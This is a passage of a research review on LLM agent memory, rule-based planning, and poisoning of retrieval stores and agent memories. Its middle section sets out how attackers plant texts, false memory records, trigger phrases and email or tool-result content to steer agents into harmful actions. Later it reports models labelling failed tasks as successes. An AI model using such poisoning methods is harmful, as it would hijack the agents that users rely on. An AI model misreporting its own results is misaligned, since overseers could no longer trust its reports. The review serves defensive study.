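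| Combined | 29.52% | 35.63% | 53.83% | 42.88% | 49.81% | 63.50% |

Deleting rarely retrieved records shrank the memory by 60% to 85% and changed the success rate by at most 1.5 points.

Deleting records with poor results helped all three agents when the judge was strict. With the loose judge, it reduced the network agent's success by more than seven points, presumably because the judge's mistakes caused the software to delete useful records. An unreliable judge can therefore do harm both by letting bad records in and by causing good ones to be deleted.

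Some of the deleted records were correct. On the hospital questions, many came from tasks that looked similar to the new one but needed different code. Zhao, Sedghi and colleagues found the same problem in block-stacking tasks. Tracking results over several uses can identify such records without explaining why they cause errors.

*XferAgent* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2026) uses past results to rank records instead of deleting them. Several agents contribute to a shared memory, and each record has a score based on the outcomes of the tasks for which it was in the prompt, which works as a success filter for records. On 301 questions from GAIA, a test of general assistants that use tools, GPT-5.6 Luna answered 48.17% correctly without memory, between 41.86% and 47.51% with five other memory systems, and 52.16% with XferAgent. Without the record scores, XferAgent's result fell to 48.17%, the same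 as with no memory. The gain of four points is only 12 questions, so it may partly be chance.

### When a successful record makes a task fail

Even correct and relevant records can harm a model's performance. In *When Successful Memories Mislead Embodied Agents*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied negative transfer, where a model fails a task it would have solved without the retrieved records. They took 252 successful ALFWorld trajectories from *Memp* (2025), an earlier study of agent memory, and retrieved the ten most similar ones for each of 134 test tasks.

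Qwen2.5-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, completed 97 tasks (72.4%) without any records and 27 (20.1%) with the ten full trajectories in its prompt. The trajectories came from an older setup in which some commands had a different format. If a record contains "put mug 1 in/on coffeetable 1" but the game now expects "move mug 1 to coffeetable 1", a model that copies the record will get "Nothing happens", even if every other step is right. A software update could cause the same problem in any system that stores old commands.

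To remedy this, Li, Zhang and colleagues used a fixed table to translate the old commands into the current format, which changed 19 of 877 lines. The success rate rose to 82.1%, or 110 tasks.

They also developed a fuller method called MATE (Memory Adaptation for Task-Conditioned Execution). It removes old instructions from each record, translates the commands, and then lists each action with the observations before and after it, limiting the total to 2,048 tokens. It uses fixed rules and makes no additional calls to a language model.

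### Separating length from validity

The full records were also very long, which could have confused the model even if every command had been valid. Li, Zhang and colleagues therefore varied the length and the command format separately, using the same retrieved records. They also tested a 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen.

| Records in the prompt | Average tokens | 14B model | 72B model |
|---|---|---|---|
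| None | – | 72.4% | 87.3% |
| Full, old commands | 15,401 | 20.1% | 69.4% |
| Shortened, old commands | 2,004 | 23.1% | 80.6% |
| Full, commands translated | 15,342 | 82.1% | 88.1% |
| Shortened, commands translated | about 1,500 | 70.9% | 83.6% |
| MATE | 1,617 | 81.3% | 93.3% |
| Translated commands only | 290 | 79.1% | 91.8% |

For the 14B model, cutting the records to about an eighth of their length added only 3 points. Translating the commands added 62 points and left the length almost unchanged, so invalid commands caused most of the loss. Length seems to have mattered more for the 72B model, which regained 11 of its 18 lost points when the records were shortened. But a shorter prompt also contains fewer old commands, so length may not explain all of that gain.

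The other parts of MATE probably helped too. Without translation, MATE still scored 51.5% with the 14B model, compared with 23.1% for records that were shortened but otherwise unaltered. But the observations before and after each action had no clear benefit. A bare list of translated commands did almost as well with less than a fifth of the tokens, and the differences from MATE could be due to chance.

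Most of the improvement from translation recovered lost performance. Compared with using no records, MATE gained 9 points with the 14B model and 6 points with the 72B model, but only the 72B gain was statistically significant.

Li, Zhang and colleagues tested earlier memory systems on the same tasks. ExpeL scored 15.7% with the 14B model and 66.4% with the 72B model, about the same as the full records or slightly worse. Its prompts also contain whole trajectories, which probably explains the similarity. Agent Workflow Memory, which stores shorter routines, scored 68.7% and 90.3%. These results give little indication of how well either system would work with records in the current format.

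Old records can mislead newer models too. With the full records, the share of tasks that gpt-5.4-mini solved fell from 78.4% to 59.7%. It failed 38 tasks that it had solved without them, and solved 13 that it had failed.

### When unaltered records helped

Full, unaltered records were useful in three cases in the same study. In the first two, the agent collected its own records with the current commands, so there was no old format to correct.

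| Test | Model | Full records | MATE | No records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, fresh records | 14B | 79.9% | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| ScienceWorld | 14B | 38.3% | 36.9% | 25.5% |
| TravelPlanner | 14B | 1.8% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| TravelPlanner | 72B | 11.3% | 6.4% | 0.3% |

ScienceWorld is a simulated laboratory where an agent carries out tasks such as boiling water. Full records and MATE gave similar results in ScienceWorld and with fresh ALFWorld records.

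In TravelPlanner, a model must plan a trip that satisfies every requirement, including the budget. MATE replaces the records of earlier trips with a list of the kinds of requirements to settle, such as transport, meals and total cost. Full records worked better than the list, perhaps because they show how an earlier plan balanced those requirements. Success was still rare. The table shows results for the better of two ways of supplying the records.

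Shortening a record is therefore reasonable when each action depends mainly on the current surroundings, but it may remove the useful parts when an early choice limits what is possible at the end.

### Records from a different place or moment

Correcting the command format doesn't ensure that a record suits the current situation. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) moved memories between four kinds of tasks. Success on SWE-bench, a test of fixing software, rose with memory from each of the other three, while success on AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps, fell with memory from each of the other three. The experiments did not show which parts of the memories helped or hurt.

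Even within one kind of task, a larger memory can make good matches harder to find. *LifeMem* (2026) reports that an unstructured memory caused more negative transfer as tasks accumulated, because the agent retrieved irrelevant trajectories. Grouping similar trajectories greatly reduced this problem. An agent's own notes from earlier in a task can also mislead it. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), a study of agents that do AI research, describes cases in which a stored early misjudgment kept an agent on a poor approach when starting over would have worked better.

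A record can also help at one step of a task and distract at another. In the mug task, the robot no longer needs advice about finding mugs once it is holding one. In *MemCompiler*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this with Qwen2.5-14B on ALFWorld. The model completed 46.27% of the tasks without memory and 35.03% with all the retrieved records in its prompt from the start. When a second model read the same records and passed on only what suited the current step, success rose to 82.16%.

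The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of timing, because Ding and colleagues trained the second model, partly by rewarding it when the agent completed a task. The second model also kept notes on the agent's progress and the state of the room. When it had only the goal and past actions instead of these notes, the success rate was 73.94%. Ding and colleagues' baseline was much lower than the 72.4% that Li, Zhang and colleagues measured for a model of the same family and size, so the two studies' scores are not directly comparable.

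### Rules and a state check in RPMS

In *RPMS*, Yuan, Yuan and Xie (2026) combined a memory with written rules and tested how much each contributed. A small program tracks the robot's location, what it is holding, which containers are open, and where it last saw each object. The rules cover three kinds of knowledge: general advice, such as searching open surfaces before closed containers; procedures for each type of task; and the preconditions and effects of each command. All the rules go into the prompt as text, so the model can still break them.

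The memory came from 140 training tasks. It held 64 short sequences of successful actions, 157 lessons from failed actions, and 12 descriptions of commands that had worked. In one successful sequence, from a task that required a hot mug, the robot opens the fridge, picks up a mug from the countertop, carries it to the microwave, opens the door and heats it.

Heating a mug doesn't require the fridge. The robot was presumably still looking for the mug at that point, but the software stored the action because the whole sequence succeeded. An agent that copied the sequence would waste a move.

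A record must pass two checks before it enters the prompt. The state check requires the robot to be holding something now if it was holding something when it made the record, and to be empty-handed now if it was empty-handed then. This test is rough because it ignores where the robot is and whether a door is open.

The other check gives the rules priority over the memory. The software removes records that directly contradict a rule and adds a warning to those that only might. For example, ALFWorld's "cool" command works while the robot is holding the object, so the software removes a record that recommends putting an apple in the fridge first.

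### The two-by-two test

Yuan and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B on ALFWorld's 134 test tasks with rules, with memory, with both and with neither. The model had one attempt at each task.

| Task type | Number of tasks | Neither | Memory only | Rules only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examine an object under a lamp | 18 | 55.6% | 11.1% | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| Put an object somewhere | 24 | 33.3% | 70.8% | 75.0% | 79.2% |
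| Clean an object | 31 | 29.0% | 38.7% | 41.9% | 54.8% |
| Cool an object | 21 | 42.9% | 52.4% | 61.9% | 47.6% |
| Heat an object | 23 | 30.4% | 26.1% | 52.2% | 65.2% |
| Put two objects somewhere | 17 | 29.4% | 41.2% | 35.3% | 41.2% |
| All tasks | 134 | 35.8% | 41.0% | 50.7% | 59.7% |

The rules alone added 14.9 points and the memory alone added 5.2. Together they added 23.9 points, 3.8 more than the sum of their separate gains. The rules include a procedure for each type of task, such as finding an object, taking it to the right appliance and putting it away. Some of the gain from the rules may therefore come from these procedures, not just from the stated preconditions.

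Memory alone lowered success most in the lamp tasks, from ten of 18 to two. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to unfiltered memories, but the state check seems to have been on in the memory-only test, because they also report that turning it off lowered the overall score by another 3.7 points. The rules alone also lowered success in the lamp tasks, to six, but with rules and memory together it rose to 12. With so few tasks, it is hard to tell how much of this pattern is real. In the heating tasks, memory alone lowered success by only one task.

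Adding memory to the rules also reduced successes in the cooling tasks from 13 to 10 out of 21. Yuan and colleagues suggest that lessons from earlier failures conflicted with the rules for the "cool" command.

The benefit of memory depended on resolving such conflicts. When the software put rules and memories into the prompt without checking for contradictions, overall success was 47.8%, lower than with the rules alone. Adding warnings alone gave 53.0%, removing contradictory records alone gave 55.2%, and doing both gave 59.7%.

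The evidence for the rules is stronger than the evidence for the memory. The improvement from the rules alone was statistically significant. For the combined system, Yuan and colleagues had task-by-task results only for the version with warnings. That version solved 28 tasks that the rules alone had not, but failed 25 that the rules alone had solved, a difference well within chance. The full version solved 12 more tasks than the rules alone, but Yuan and colleagues did not test whether that gain was significant.

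A second test, with GPT-4 in ScienceWorld, gave a similar ranking. The average score out of 100 was 44.9 with neither source, 46.0 with memory alone, 51.3 with rules alone and 54.0 with both. Yuan and colleagues had to rewrite the task procedures and command rules for the new environment. However, Bui and colleagues' work on logs suggests that a program could infer some of the preconditions.

They also tested the full system on ALFWorld with two stronger models.

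| Model | Ordinary prompt | RPMS | Gain in points | Failed tasks, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.8% | 59.7% | 23.9 | 86 and 54 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 72.4% | 88.1% | 15.7 | 37 and 16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.6% | 98.5% | 11.9 | 18 and 2 |

The stronger models gained fewer percentage points, but they had fewer failures to correct. RPMS cut the number of failed tasks by 37% for the smallest model, 57% for the 70B model and 89% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Yuan and colleagues did not test rules and memory separately with the two larger models, so the memory's share of those gains is unknown.

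## Tampering with stored documents and records, 2024 to 2026

RPMS removes records that contradict its rules, but like most memory systems it is designed on the assumption that nobody has planted any. Similarity search ranks entries by content, regardless of who wrote them, so anyone who can add an entry may be able to influence a plan. Suppose a household robot's memory contains a false record of successfully heating soup in a metal bowl. When a person asks for hot soup, the software may retrieve that record, and the agent will tend to copy it, as agents do with records that are wrong by accident.

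Researchers call tampering with stored documents and records "poisoning". The attacker often needs no access to the language model, because many systems store text from outside, such as web pages, emails and the output of software tools.

### Five texts among millions

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, measured how tampering with a text collection affects question answering. They picked 100 questions from each of three collections of 2.7 million to 8.8 million texts. For each question, they chose a wrong answer and added five texts supporting it. They assumed that an attacker could add text, for instance by editing Wikipedia, but could not read the collection or query the language model.

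With Google's PaLM 2, the system gave the attacker's chosen wrong answer to between 91% and 99% of the questions, depending on the collection. Without tampering, it answered 70% to 83% of them correctly.

Five tampered texts are about two in a million of the smallest collection. But the model read only the five texts that the search returned, and about 96% of those were tampered, so the tampered share of the whole collection is a poor measure of the risk. When the search returned 50 texts instead of five, at most a tenth were tampered, but the attack still worked on 41% of the questions from one collection. The attack hardly affected questions it did not target. In a test of 1,000 such questions, the search returned tampered texts for three and none of the answers changed, so routine testing would probably miss the problem.

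Correct texts in a collection give some protection against tampered ones. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, found that the same attack succeeded 62% of the time on one collection, and 11% after they added many more texts with correct answers. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) explains that the attack works only when more of the retrieved texts are tampered than correct. The success of a version of that paper's own attack fell less in Zhang and colleagues' test, from 88% to 50%. A company's private store may offer less protection than Wikipedia, since it may record a fact only once.

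### False records in an agent's memory

In *AgentPoison*, Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024) added false examples to the stores of three agents. Each example led to a harmful action, such as a car stopping suddenly. The table averages the results over two language models and two types of search model.

| Agent | False entries added | Share of the store | Intended harm occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 20 to 23,000 | 0.09% | 57.5% |
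| Answering questions | 4 to 10,000 | 0.04% | 68.5% |
| Hospital records | 2 to 700 | 0.29% | 61.6% |

The overall average success rate is about 63%. The paper's abstract gives a rate above 80%, but that matches how often the search returned only false entries. For requests without the attacker's trigger phrase, accuracy fell by less than one point on average.

The attack works only if the attacker can write to the store and the user's request contains the trigger phrase. Chen and colleagues also used the inner workings of an embedding model to find the phrase, but phrases found with one model often worked with others.

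Later attacks have fewer requirements, and *MemoryGraft* (2025) works without a trigger phrase. It plants false records of successful runs through ordinary documents, such as a software package's README file, and the agent retrieves these records when a similar task arises.

### One email or one tool result

Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, showed that an attacker could influence an agent's memory by sending a message. They tested office assistants that read email and calendar invitations. In one message, the attacker falsely claimed that a colleague's address had changed, and the assistant later sent the colleague's mail to the attacker. Across five memory systems and four language models, the assistants stored the false content about 98% of the time and acted on it about 60% of the time.

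ExpeL, which stores successful runs, was the least vulnerable, with rates between 28% and 63%. Torres and colleagues suggest that its agent treats old runs as examples, not facts. But when they switched to a hidden instruction from AgentDojo, an existing test of such attacks, ExpeL's agent followed it about 92% of the time, while most of the other systems almost never did.

In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) followed the effects over a longer period. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna worked through series of 3 to 35 tasks in areas such as banking and travel. The researchers added one piece of text to one tool result during the first task, then counted harmful actions in later tasks. They also tested texts that a second model had refined in trial runs.

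| Memory system | Series affected, basic text | Series affected, refined text | Later tasks affected, refined text |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM (linked notes) | 46% | 71% | 44% |
| Memora (facts linked to past episodes) | 39% | 67% | 30% |
| Graphiti (network of facts) | 25% | 30% | 9% |
| Letta (layers of memory) | 17% | 51% | 46% |
| Mem0 (extracted facts) | 15% | 40% | 21% |

Graphiti nearly always stored the tampered text, but its search returned that text in only about a third of later tasks. The search returns short facts extracted from each session, which can leave out the tampered part.

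A fuller memory also weakened the attack. After about 50 ordinary conversations, tampering affected at most 5.3% of later tasks. It still affected 45% of the task series with Memora, but none with Letta. These series mixed tasks from several areas, so the figures are not directly comparable with those in the table.

In all five systems, the tampered content also spread to entries written after later tasks, so deleting the original entry may not be enough to repair a memory.

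### Misleading memories made from genuine records

An attacker may be able to mislead an agent using only true records. For example, if the agent's memory keeps only the runs in which skipping a safety check did no harm, the agent may learn that the check is unnecessary.

In *MemForm*, Pan, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested changes of this kind on six models from 2026. They changed which records the agent kept, the order in which it processed them, or the context that showed where a lesson applied. They also tested fabricated records and false lessons written straight into memory. To isolate the effect of tampering, they counted only questions that the agent had answered correctly both without memory and with untampered memory.

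The tampering's average success rate ranged from 35% for Claude Sonnet 5 on multiple-choice questions to 87% for Gemini 3.7 Flash on questions with written answers. Pan and colleagues controlled the records directly, so these figures measure how strongly tampering affects an agent, not how easily an outsider could tamper with the records. On the questions that tested selective memory, DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave the right answer 29% of the time when given a misleading selection of the records and 96% of the time when given all of them.

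### Unsafe answers from harmless documents

Retrieval can also make a model less safe when nobody has tampered with anything. An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, asked 11 models 5,592 harmful questions that they should have refused, with and without five paragraphs retrieved from Wikipedia. Eight of the models behaved markedly differently with retrieval, giving many more unsafe answers. The table gives the share of unsafe answers for four of the 11.

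| Model | No retrieval | Harmless paragraphs | At least one harmful paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Gemma 7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |

The last column covers only 5.3% of the questions, many of them about malware, so the questions may explain part of the difference. For Llama 3 8B, the overall rate with retrieval was 9.2%, and 82% of the unsafe answers followed harmless paragraphs. Gemma's low rate is misleading because the model often failed to use the paragraphs at all and refused 22% of ordinary questions in a separate test.

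An and colleagues found two patterns in these answers. Sometimes a model put harmless information to harmful use, such as turning a paragraph about police tracking vehicles by GPS into advice on evading pursuit. At other times, the model added harmful details from its own knowledge, despite instructions to use only the paragraphs. An and colleagues suspect that safety training, which mostly uses plain questions, carries over poorly to requests to summarize documents. Even one paragraph could change a model's behavior, and more paragraphs tended to make that behavior worse.

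These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the effect may be smaller or larger in current models. Removing tampered entries cannot fix this problem, because the paragraphs were harmless.

### Filters that judge the text

The simplest defense looks for suspicious wording. Torres and colleagues ran their messages through DataFilter, a model trained to detect hidden instructions, and it caught none. When asked to look for such instructions, GPT-5.4-mini caught 85% of the messages worded as commands but only 6% of those that stated false facts or made polite requests. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) also found that defenses against hidden instructions only partly protect memories.

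Filters for document collections often have better published results, but some of those results depend on how researchers made the tampered texts. Zou and colleagues' texts contained the target question word for word. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, deleted the question and changed nothing else. The search still returned 93% of the texts for the questions they targeted, but the share that a filter called RAGuard missed rose from 19% to 76%.

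Filters also block genuine documents, from 0.3% to 42% of them in Kumar and Sahaym's tests. The filter with the lowest rate, which flags improbable text, missed all of Zou and colleagues' texts for one set of questions. Of 21 published evaluations of defenses, 12 did not report how often the defense blocked genuine documents at the setting intended for practical use.

### Checking the source

A system can also consider who supplied an entry. AM-Sentry, a defense by Torres and colleagues, has a language model score each message before storing it. The score reflects the sender, the possible harm, and conflicts with existing memories. A second check screens entries when the agent retrieves them.

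With the strictest settings, the average attack success rate fell below 12% for three language models and to 20% for Llama 3.1 8B. Performance on ordinary office tasks dropped only slightly. With A-MEM, the overlap between the assistant's answers and the reference answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by at most 0.04. Llama lost some accuracy because it blocked many legitimate messages. The defense is probably less effective against insiders, since it gives colleagues a trust score of 0.8 out of 1 and unknown outsiders 0.

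When an agent rewrites its memory, it has to preserve the labels that show where the information came from. *MemLineage* (2026) points out that an agent's summary of a tampered message can look exactly like a summary of a genuine one. The paper's system therefore attaches a signed trust label to each entry and records which earlier entries a summary came from.

### Checking agreement among entries

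If an attacker controls only a few of the retrieved texts, the untampered ones can still determine the answer. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024) has the model process retrieved texts separately and then combines the results. This reduced the attack success rate from over 90% to about 10%. On one set of questions without tampering, accuracy was 71% with the defense and 69% without it. The method could also guarantee a correct answer for 38% of those questions under the kind of tampering it covers.

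Another version of this idea is to check whether documents contradict each other. *ReliabilityRAG* (2025) combines such a check with scores for each document's reliability. When Kumar and Sahaym tested the contradiction check, it blocked 42% of genuine documents. The collections they tested also contained tampered texts, which may have made some genuine documents seem inconsistent with the rest.

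Voting fails when most of the retrieved entries are the attacker's. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the search returned only false entries in about 81% of cases.

A-MemGuard is a defense against false records in agents' memories. As *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) describes it, the agent reasons from each retrieved record separately, and the software removes records that lead to unusual reasoning. It also stores lessons from the failures it detects. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) reports that this works when there are few false records but fails when an attacker adds enough consistent ones to form the majority.

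### Checking the resulting action

The last option is to check the agent's actions before it takes them. Task Shield tests whether the agent's behavior serves the user's task. A precondition check is not enough, because sending an invoice to an attacker's address is a valid command.

Pan and colleagues adapted Task Shield and A-MemGuard to their tests. The table shows how often tampering succeeded against DeepSeek-V4-Flash on multiple-choice questions. The last row shows how often each defense spoiled an answer that had been correct with untampered memory.

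| What the tampering changed | No defense | Task Shield | A-MemGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lesson written directly into memory | 31.7% | 30.3% | 31.7% |
| Some records fabricated | 66.2% | 60.7% | 63.9% |
| Context of genuine records | 70.4% | 63.8% | 66.1% |
| Which genuine records the agent kept | 68.9% | 63.6% | 69.9% |
| Order of genuine records | 56.8% | 53.0% | 21.4% |
| Correct answers spoiled, no tampering | – | 1.2% | 2.4% |

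Both defenses had only small drawbacks, but neither prevented most of the harm. Task Shield helped slightly against every kind of tampering. A-MemGuard helped a lot when only the order of the records had changed, but not when the agent had kept a misleading selection of them. In that case the remaining records are consistent with one another, and the evidence against them is no longer in the memory.

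## How much constraints still help stronger models, 2025 and 2026

Researchers built many of these filters and checks for models that made frequent mistakes. Stronger models make fewer errors for them to remove, which is why RPMS added fewer points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 than for Llama 3.1 8B. On familiar puzzles, there may be almost nothing left to gain. Gemini 3 Flash solved 98% of a set of ordinary block-stacking problems without help. When researchers added one unusual rule to each problem, it solved 59%.

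### One added sentence

These figures come from *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* by Huang, Mohan and colleagues, who published their first results in October 2025 and later added Gemini 3 Flash. They wrote 100 short constraints by hand for each of two domains. In Blocksworld, a robot arm rearranges stacks of blocks. In CoinCollector, an agent looks for a coin in a house.

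Suppose a red block is on a blue one, a yellow block is beside them, and the goal is to swap the red and blue blocks. The robot can do this in four actions: lift the red block off, put it down, pick up the blue block and stack it on the red one. If a person adds that the yellow block must move immediately after the red one, the robot needs six actions, because it has to pick up the yellow block and put it down before it touches the blue one.

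The table shows the share of correct plans without and with a constraint when the models wrote the plans directly. Software checked every plan against rules that included the constraint.

| Model | Blocksworld | CoinCollector | Blocksworld, 50 blocks | Blocksworld, nonsense names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 98%, 59% | 93%, 57% | 97%, 42% | 88%, 25% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91%, 54% | 89%, 49% | 44%, 31% | 24%, 15% |
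| DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning | 92%, 48% | 84%, 48% | 68%, 25% | 33%, 12% |
| Qwen3-32B | 61%, 28% | 96%, 52% | 4%, 3% | 10%, 4% |

Huang, Mohan and colleagues conclude that adding a one-sentence constraint roughly halves performance across four reasoning models, four sets of problems and the four formal languages discussed below. The loss varies, though. The constraint eliminated about 40% of Gemini's successes in ordinary Blocksworld and about 70% when nonsense words replaced the names of the blocks and actions. The nonsense names alone lowered Gemini's success rate by 10 points and the constraint alone by 39, but together they lowered it by 73.

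Disobeying rules accounts for only part of this loss. Some of the constraints replace part of the original description, for example by stating that all the blocks start on the table, so it may have been unclear which version applied. A few constraints also make the problem impossible. For example, no plan can put the blue block on the red one if no stack may be higher than one block. But impossible problems can't explain the whole drop, because Gemini solved 76% of the same constrained Blocksworld problems with the help of a symbolic planner.

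### Constraints that apply over time

*LEXICON* (Mantenoglou, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) uses a program to write constraints that keep each problem solvable. The program finds the shortest plan for an ordinary problem, then looks for constraints that rule out this plan but leave another solution. A constraint can require something to be true always, at some point, during at most one stretch of the plan, or before or after something else.

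In one example, an agent in BabyAI's grid of rooms has to reach a red ball, which takes four actions. The program added the constraints that the green door must stay locked, the agent must visit room 1, and a purple box must be in room 3 at that time or later. The shortest plan then takes 14 actions. OpenAI's o3 failed because it tried to pick up the box without facing it, Claude 3.7 Sonnet because it tried to put the box down in front of a door, and DeepSeek-R1 because it ignored the constraint about the box.

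More constraints led to worse results. In Blocksworld, o3 found a shortest plan for 76% of problems with one constraint, 30% with three, 26% with five, 10% with seven and 0% with ten. Each figure covers 30 problems. With ten constraints, most of the reasoning models failed to write any valid plan, even a longer one, for most problems. Plans also get longer as constraints are added, so these results don't separate the difficulty of following more rules from that of writing a longer plan.

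o3's Blocksworld plans followed the required format in every case that Mantenoglou and colleagues report, so formatting mistakes don't explain its decline. Other models often broke the format. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 96% of its plans for Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle) with ten constraints. The checker then replaced each misformatted action with the permitted action spelled most like it, which may have turned some correct steps into wrong ones.

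A symbolic planner could solve these problems, since grading the models required the length of the shortest plan. Creating a problem, solving it and checking an answer took about a tenth of the time a language model took to write a plan. But the planner received the rules in PDDL, while the models had to work from an English description.

The models in these two studies date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may lose less. But models still made planning errors in mid-2026. In Armony and colleagues' Satellite tests, GPT 6 Sol's plans nearly always ran but usually failed to reach the goal, even without added constraints.

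### A strong model with a fixed set of tools

*From Language to Action* (Shaji, Huppertz and colleagues, March 2026) gives more support to the view that a good model can manage by itself. In this study, four language models controlled a simulated household robot without a symbolic planner or a separate verifier. The robot had to put a mug, a box and a cube on a shelf, then swap the mug and the cube. The swap requires a temporary place for one of them because the robot can hold only one object.

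| Model | Putting objects away | Swapping two objects |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 100% (18 runs) | 100% (16 runs) |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 100% (311 runs) | 75.5% (306 runs) |
| Qwen3 Coder | 80% (400 runs) | 66.2% (320 runs) |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% (84 runs) | 44.4% (81 runs) |

Claude's record is not conclusive, because the objects started in the same places every time and a model that failed one swap in ten would still have a 19% chance of completing 16 in a row. The comparison also puts DeepSeek and Qwen at a disadvantage, because Shaji and colleagues ran compressed versions of both, and compression can reduce quality.

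The robot's tools also imposed constraints. The models could act only through a fixed list of commands, such as "Move-To", "Grab" and "Place", and a failed command returned the reason, for instance that the robot was already holding something. Many models took the request to put all the objects away literally and tried to shelve the television. The simulator prevented this, and they then moved the right objects. The study therefore suggests that a strong model may not need a planner as well as such tools, but it doesn't show that the model could do without the tools' checks.

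DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Qwen all reported some failures as successes. DeepSeek reported success in every run, including about 75 failed swaps. Sometimes a model refused to start a task, treating it as already finished. Claude never failed, so its runs don't show whether it would have reported a failure correctly.

These reports also went into the agents' memory. Qwen became slightly worse at swapping as its memory grew, and Shaji and colleagues suspect that failed runs labeled as successes caused the decline. They recommend having a person or a separate program confirm each result before the software stores it.

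### Having the model write the rules

A model that has trouble planning under a constraint may still translate the constraint into formal rules that a symbolic planner can use to search for a plan. An engineer wrote the rules for SCLPlan, but Huang, Mohan and colleagues had the models write them. Each model first wrote PDDL for the ordinary problem, then edited it to add the constraint. The table compares the results with those for plans the models wrote directly.

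| Model | Blocksworld, direct | Blocksworld, PDDL | CoinCollector, direct | CoinCollector, PDDL | Nonsense names, direct | Nonsense names, PDDL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 59% | 74% | 57% | 57% | 25% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 54% | 42% | 49% | 39% | 15% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning | 48% | 37% | 48% | 38% | 12% | 33% |
| Qwen3-32B | 28% | 14% | 52% | 18% | 4% | 27% |

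With ordinary names, writing PDDL helped only Gemini, and only in Blocksworld. With nonsense names, it helped all four models, probably because a symbolic planner treats every name as an arbitrary symbol. The two-stage approach was important for Gemini in Blocksworld, where its success rate was only 60% when it wrote the rules and the constraint together.

Models also make mistakes in PDDL. When they could correct their files up to three times using error messages, DeepSeek-R1's Blocksworld score rose from 42% to 56% and Gemini's from 74% to 76%. In most of the remaining errors, the file misstated the problem or the constraint but a planner could still read it, and a planner can't detect that kind of error.

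The constraints also lowered most scores in the other three languages: PDDL3, which has special syntax for constraints over time; code for SMT, a type of constraint solver; and linear temporal logic. The models usually did worse with PDDL3 than with ordinary PDDL because they made more syntax errors in it, even though PDDL3 seems well suited to the task.

### Checking a domain as the model writes it

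In November 2026, Liu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Domain Model Generation and Refinements for LLM-Symbolic Planning*, described a system that checks a domain while the model writes it. The model receives the name of each action, the types of object it involves, and a short description of what it changes. It has to work out the preconditions itself. The system works in stages:

1. A program extracts relations from the descriptions, such as "robot, at, room", and adds definitions from two public dictionaries of word meanings.
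2. The model writes one action at a time. A program checks the syntax, and a language model looks for inconsistencies, such as using both "tile-clear" and "tile-free" for the same condition. The model gets up to three attempts at each action.
3. Symbolic planners try to solve one sample problem with the complete domain. If none finds a plan, language models discuss the planners' error messages and suggest changes, and the model rewrites the actions. This stage also allows up to three attempts.

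Liu and colleagues then kept each domain fixed and gave the planners ten new problems in each of ten domains. The table shows the average share of problems for which a planner found a plan.

| Method | DeepSeek-v4-flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the domain in a single pass | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| Rewriting it after planner errors, without the other checks | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| Reasoning in writing first | 0.86 | 0.84 |
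| Best other method without the true domain | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Full system | 0.95 | 0.93 |

The full system scored much higher than a single pass, but asking the model to reason first produced most of that gain. The full system's lead over the best alternative was 6 or 7 points. With DeepSeek, most of that lead came from Barman, a bartending domain where the full system scored 0.47 and every other method scored 0. The full system used two to three times as many tokens as a single pass.

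This score can also count a problem as solved when the plan is wrong. If the model omits the rule that a container must be open, for example, a planner may find a plan that takes the mug through the closed microwave door. Liu and colleagues partly addressed this by comparing the generated rules with the true ones. On average, the generated domains contained 97% to 99% of the true preconditions and effects, but the comparison did not count extra rules that were wrong.

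A few omissions can still matter in a complicated domain. GPT-5-mini's version of Barman lacked roughly eight of the domain's 109 preconditions and effects, and the planners using it found plans for only a third of the test problems.

### Training with a checker's verdict

Another approach is to train the model to follow the constraints. The model writes several plans for each problem, and a checker gives a reward of 1 to each valid plan and 0 to the others. Training then makes the valid plans more likely. Unlike a verifier that selects among finished plans, this training changes the model, so it can later plan without the checker.

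In July 2026, Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CARL*, added a second reward for paying attention to constraints. The software removes the constraints from the request and measures how much this changes the probabilities of the model's output:

```
reward = verdict + 0.001 × KL(with constraints, without constraints)
```

KL divergence measures how different two sets of probabilities are, and it is 0 if they are identical. Suppose a model is equally likely to plan a trip by bus or by car. If a request not to drive raises the probability of the bus to 0.9, the KL divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. It is also about 0.37 if the request raises the probability of the car to 0.9 instead. The second reward therefore encourages the model to react to a constraint, whether or not it obeys. Only the reward based on the checker's verdict encourages it to obey. When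 Qi and colleagues made the second reward ten times as large, accuracy fell far below the level reached with the checker's verdict alone.

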